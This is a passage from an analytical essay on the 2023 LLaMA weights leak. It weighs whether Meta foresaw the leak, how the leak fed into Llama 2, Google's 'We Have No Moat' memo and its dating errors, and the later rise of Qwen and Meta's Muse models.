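This is the best evidence that Meta foresaw a leak and accepted it, but it is not very strong. Zuckerberg was speaking three months after the leak, when the results had been good for Meta and he was preparing a successor to LLaMA. People often describe an outcome as natural once it has happened. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the attempt to restrict LLaMA sound more like a failure, telling Goldman that "it felt a bit like Swiss cheese."

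By the time of the podcast, the distinction between the release and the leak had already started to blur. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* called LLaMA "half-published, half-leaked", and Zuckerberg spoke of a "limited open source release". Kadrey and colleagues' amended complaint quotes a later statement by Meta about the model that "tens of thousands are now using it to innovate". That is far more than the 4,000 researchers in the newspaper's account. Either Meta approved many more people after the leak, or it was taking credit for users it had never approved.

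### From the leak to Llama 2

LeCun told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised him and other Meta leaders. Developers wanted a model they could control. A law firm, for example, could train and own a specialised version. Some developers wrote directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging the company to open-source the technology. The leaders began holding weekly calls about whether to release the next model openly.

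LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, were in favour. They thought outside developers would make the model better, sooner and at lower cost. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something customers were used to getting free, and what the legal consequences would be if somebody used it for hacking. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, recalled that Zuckerberg talked to people on every side. LeCun recalled that Zuckerberg eventually said, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

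Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and most commercial use. It restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly to deter its largest competitors. The leak contributed to the decision to release it openly by showing Meta's leaders how many people wanted such a model. LeCun had been arguing for open release before LLaMA existed, and the Paris team had asked to release Genesis openly, so the idea did not come from the leak. Without the leak, Meta might still have released Llama 2 openly, though perhaps later or after a harder argument.

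Meta's gains from the leak don't show that Meta planned it, even though the Google employee's memo named Meta as the winner. Meta would have gained the same free improvements and attention whether it had arranged the leak or been the victim of one. At most, the gains suggest a motive, and LeCun's arguments are better evidence of that because they predate the leak.

The debate over Llama 2 makes it unlikely that Meta planned the leak. If Meta's leaders had used the leak to release LLaMA, they would hardly have been surprised that developers wanted the model, or have needed weekly calls to decide whether to release its successor openly. A leak was also a poor way to get the benefits of openness, because law-abiding companies could not build products on the leaked weights. Its one advantage over an open release was deniability, but Senators Blumenthal and Hawley still blamed Meta in an angry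 letter.

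## Whether the leak set off the open-model boom

The claim that the leak started a boom is well known in large part because of an internal Google document, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". (A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors.) An anonymous person shared the document on a public Discord server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, said they had verified the memo and that their only changes were to reformat it and remove links to internal pages. They also said it was one employee's opinion, and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it.

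The next day, Bloomberg's *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) identified the author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, who did not respond to a request for comment. Bloomberg reported that he had posted the memo on an internal Google system in early April and that colleagues had shared it thousands of times. The published version must be a little later, because its timeline runs to 15 April. Sernau may have kept adding to it.

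### What the memo argued

Sernau's argument begins with the leak, which gave outsiders their first really capable base model. They could improve it for about $100 each time with LoRA, the cheap fine-tuning method behind Alpaca-LoRA. Meta's licence hardly slowed them down, because suing individuals for experimenting at home was impractical.

Sernau was especially impressed that people could add LoRA corrections together. One person might teach a model to follow instructions, and another could then add dialogue. The combined correction can be more complex than any of its parts. Two corrections of rank 8 can add up to one of rank 16, and 512 rank-8 corrections could in principle reach the full rank of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. A company that trains a new model from scratch loses all these corrections. Sernau therefore expected many small improvements to overcome the giant models' head start.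 He wrote that outsiders were already doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

If that was right, neither Google nor OpenAI could keep a lead. Their researchers kept changing employers and taking secrets with them, and customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Meta was "the one clear winner", since outsiders were improving its architecture for free and it could use their improvements in its own products. Sernau wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and try to lead the open-source community.

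The weakest step in the argument is the claim that cheap improvements would let open models overtake those of the largest companies. Later that May, the Koala team found in its imitation study that extra fine-tuning data did little for a model, while a larger base model helped a lot. Accumulating LoRA updates is still fine-tuning, so it may not make up for a weaker base model.

### Errors in its timeline

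The memo ends with a timeline of the spring's events, and some of its dates are wrong.

| Event | Date in the memo | Date in records from the time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi | 12 March | 11 March |
| Alpaca | 13 March | 13 March |
| Alpaca-LoRA | 13 March | 14 March |
| llama.cpp on a MacBook | 18 March | 10 March |
| Vicuna | 19 March | 30 March |
| Koala | 3 April | 3 April |

The memo gets the order of events wrong for llama.cpp. It says the slow Raspberry Pi version set the stage for efforts to shrink the model and Gerganov's fast laptop version followed, but Gerganov published his program first.

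The Vicuna error matters more, because it makes progress appear to speed up. The memo links to Vicuna's announcement, whose web address contains the correct date. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, pointed out that Sernau took a chart from that announcement and added his own labels. Those labels put Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna only one week after Alpaca, but with the correct dates both gaps are 17 days. In an entry dated five days before Vicuna came out, the memo also lists Vicuna among the models that GPT4All had gathered in one place.

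The chart's scores are GPT-4's grades, so they have all the weaknesses of the Vicuna test. A heading about Koala goes further and says that real people "can't tell the difference" between an open 13B model and ChatGPT, but the Koala raters had only said which answer they preferred.

Even so, progress was fast. In mid-March, a Pixel 6 phone needed 26 seconds to produce each token. By Sernau's account, it was producing five tokens a second when he wrote the memo, 130 times as fast.

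### How informed readers replied

Willison thought the memo was probably real, but that its analysis would be sound even if it wasn't. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford laboratory, replied the day after publication that AI had always been a community effort. It praised Google for releasing its T5 language models openly and worried about rumours that Google and OpenAI were now "thinking of going it alone". The reply argued for openness more than it assessed whether open models would win.

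Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, believed the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, according to an interview two months later that Roth reports in *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real*. He had not read the memo in detail. He argued that Google and DeepMind had produced many of the past breakthroughs and would produce more. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he had found a real gap in the memo, which contains little about where the next much better base model would come from.

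None of them disputed the claim about the leak itself, and other writers repeated it. By the end of May, Schneier and Waldo (2023) had given much the same account in their Slate article, *Big Tech Isn’t Prepared for A.I.’s Next Chapter*.

### What would have happened without it

Without the leak, the university teams would probably still have built their chatbots and published their training data, but far fewer people could have run the chatbots at home. Meta had approved so many applicants that someone else might well have posted the weights a few weeks later if llamanon had not. It is harder to say what hobbyists would have done if LLaMA had stayed private all year.

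They would have had other models to work with. This table gives the largest model in each family and roughly how much text its developers trained it on.

| Model | Developer | Weights available | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 | 470 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 | 350 |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | Early 2023 | 12 | 300 |
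| LLaMA | Meta | March 2023 (leak) | 65 | 1,400 |
| Cerebras-GPT | Cerebras | March 2023 | 13 | 260 |
| MPT-7B | MosaicML | May 2023 | 7 | 1,000 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | Together | May–June 2023 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | May 2023 | 40 | 1,000 |

Many home computers could have held an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which would take up about 11 GB at llama.cpp's 4.5 bits per weight. BLOOM, also older, would need about 100 GB. But both were much weaker than LLaMA for their size, partly because they were trained on much less text. Even the smallest LLaMA was trained on more than twice as much text as GPT-NeoX.

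Without the leak, people could still have made chatbots from older open models. On 24 March 2023 the software company Databricks announced Dolly, which it had made by fine-tuning GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, on Alpaca's training examples. Dolly followed instructions reasonably well, but not as well as ChatGPT. A boom built on models like this would have been smaller, at least at first.

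Cerebras, a chip company, released its models on 28 March under a licence that allowed commercial use. Sernau wrote in his memo that, thanks to them, the community no longer depended on LLaMA. This was premature, because Cerebras had trained its 13B model on about a quarter as much text as LLaMA-13B. It had used 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that Meta had deliberately exceeded. Sernau compared the 13B model only with copies of GPT-3.

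A real substitute for LLaMA arrived on 5 May, nine weeks after the leak, when MosaicML released MPT-7B, which it said matched LLaMA-7B. The company put the cost of training at about $200,000, so a start-up could afford to train a base model of this size. Falcon-40B followed later that month.

The leak may have encouraged some of these releases, but it was hardly necessary for them. Falcon's developers started training the 40B model in December 2022, before Meta announced LLaMA. The RedPajama project aimed to rebuild LLaMA's training data from the description in Meta's published paper. It is less certain that Meta would have released Llama 2 openly without the leak, since interest in the leaked model helped persuade the company to do so in July.

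The leak probably gave hobbyists a good base model two to five months earlier than they would otherwise have had one. The gap would have been two months if MPT-7B had still come out on schedule and been good enough, and five if hobbyists had needed to wait for Llama 2. It would have been longer if Meta had kept Llama 2 restricted, though Mistral 7B, a strong model from a French start-up, came out in September 2023. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta, so that model owed more to LLaMA's researchers than to the leak.

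### The boom that had already started

There is good evidence that hobbyists were already flocking to open models before the leak, so it may have sped up the boom by a few months rather than started it. The memo compares LLaMA with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights came out in August 2022. People quickly began using LoRA and similar methods to teach it new artistic styles.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced this change in Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Between then and early 2024, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 per cent to more than half. The researchers link the shift to Stable Diffusion and do not mention the LLaMA leak. Among the most popular models, image generators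 accounted for 28 per cent of downloads in 2023 and text generators for 11 per cent.

These figures understate the leak's importance, because they leave out anyone who got LLaMA by torrent. They also cover every kind of AI model, so they can't show how fast interest in language models would have grown without LLaMA. But they make it hard to say that the leak created the wider movement.

### LLaMA's design and LLaMA's tools

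Alibaba based the architecture of its first Qwen models on LLaMA's, and DeepSeek's first language model closely followed the same design. Neither company needed the leak to do this, because Meta had described the architecture in its paper and published the code.

Studies of model ancestry miss this kind of influence. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) builds a family tree of models on Hugging Face from March 2022 to February 2026, mainly from the tags that name each model's parent. A model that borrows LLaMA's design but is trained from scratch has no parent in such a tree.

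The leak probably did more for the tools. LLaMA brought llama.cpp many users and volunteers who tested and improved it, and the program soon ran other models too. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, a group that repackages models for a desktop application built partly on llama.cpp, had 16 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any other developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

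### From Llama to Qwen

The best data on language models start too late to measure the leak directly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight models on Hugging Face from November 2023, four months after Llama 2's release. Llama then accounted for a quarter of new derivatives. Mistral overtook it, reaching 57 per cent in December, but Llama's share recovered after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and an improved version in July, and peaked at 44 per cent in August. Lambert and Brand attribute the recovery to Llama 3's permissive licence and range of sizes, both of which Meta chose.

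Qwen then took the lead. The first three rows below are from Lambert and Brand, and the last is from a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, September 2025 | 323.7 million | 325.4 million |
| Total downloads, March 2026 | 476.0 million | 942.1 million |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 11% | 69% |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face, August 2026 | About 32,000 | 151,448 |

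Download counts are a rough guide, because automated software tests can download the same small model thousands of times. Counts also differ between sources. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, against 227 million for Meta's so far in 2026. Alibaba's figure averages more than 500 million a month, while Lambert and Brand counted 154 million for Qwen in February. The two counts probably cover different sets of models, but Qwen is far ahead in both.

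Usage data show a similar pattern. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Meta had 37 per cent of open-model traffic in January 2025. By August, no Llama model was in the monthly top ten, the only models OpenRouter reported. DeepSeek, whose models people tend to use through such services, had up to 76 per cent in June 2025. By January 2026, Chinese models together had 73 per cent.

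As of May 2026, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was still the most downloaded model of its size, but Meta itself had moved on. Critics widely panned its last major Llama release, Llama 4 in April 2025, as "a dud", according to Fortune (2026). A year later Meta launched Muse Spark, a proprietary model that Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes as a clean break from Llama. Meta chose it to power its AI app and smart glasses, and features in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, according to Arab News' *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026).

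Meta then returned to open weights. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a group of small models for laptops, and Mark Zuckerberg published a long essay supporting American open-source AI. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) covers both. It says Meta launched Llama as an open-weight family in February 2023, but does not mention the application form or the leak. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta promotes it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) as a model people can run on a high-end Mac.

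### Whether open models overtook closed ones

Sernau correctly expected people to stop relying on the leaked weights as better open models appeared. But he expected those models to be "truly open", and most of the popular ones are not. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

Sernau was right about Meta for a year or two. Developers then found its ecosystem easy to leave, because they could use much the same tools with Qwen as with Llama. Hugging Face (2026) says that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. When a better base model comes out, developers mostly start again from that one and leave behind the work done on older models, which is the opposite of what would follow from Sernau's argument about accumulated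 improvements.

His boldest forecast was that open models would eventually "eclipse" those of Google and OpenAI unless the companies changed their stance. Both have since released open-weight models, Google in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025, so the forecast has not strictly been disproved. But they did not need those releases to stay ahead. As of December 2026, the strongest models are still closed, and the best open-weight ones, which are Chinese, are some months behind. Closed models also account for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, according to research cited by Longpre and colleagues, even though open ones cost about a sixth as much to deploy.

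Open models have done better among researchers, who often need to look inside a model or change it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that open-weight models made up 59 per cent of scientists' choices in papers that used several model families. Among papers that used only one family, 22 per cent used Qwen, about half of all the open-weight choices.

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, told Turing Post that he doesn't believe open models will ever catch up with closed ones, but that he thinks they will drive the next ten years of AI research. Meta seems to be hedging between open and closed models. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced model than Muse Spark Open, proprietary.
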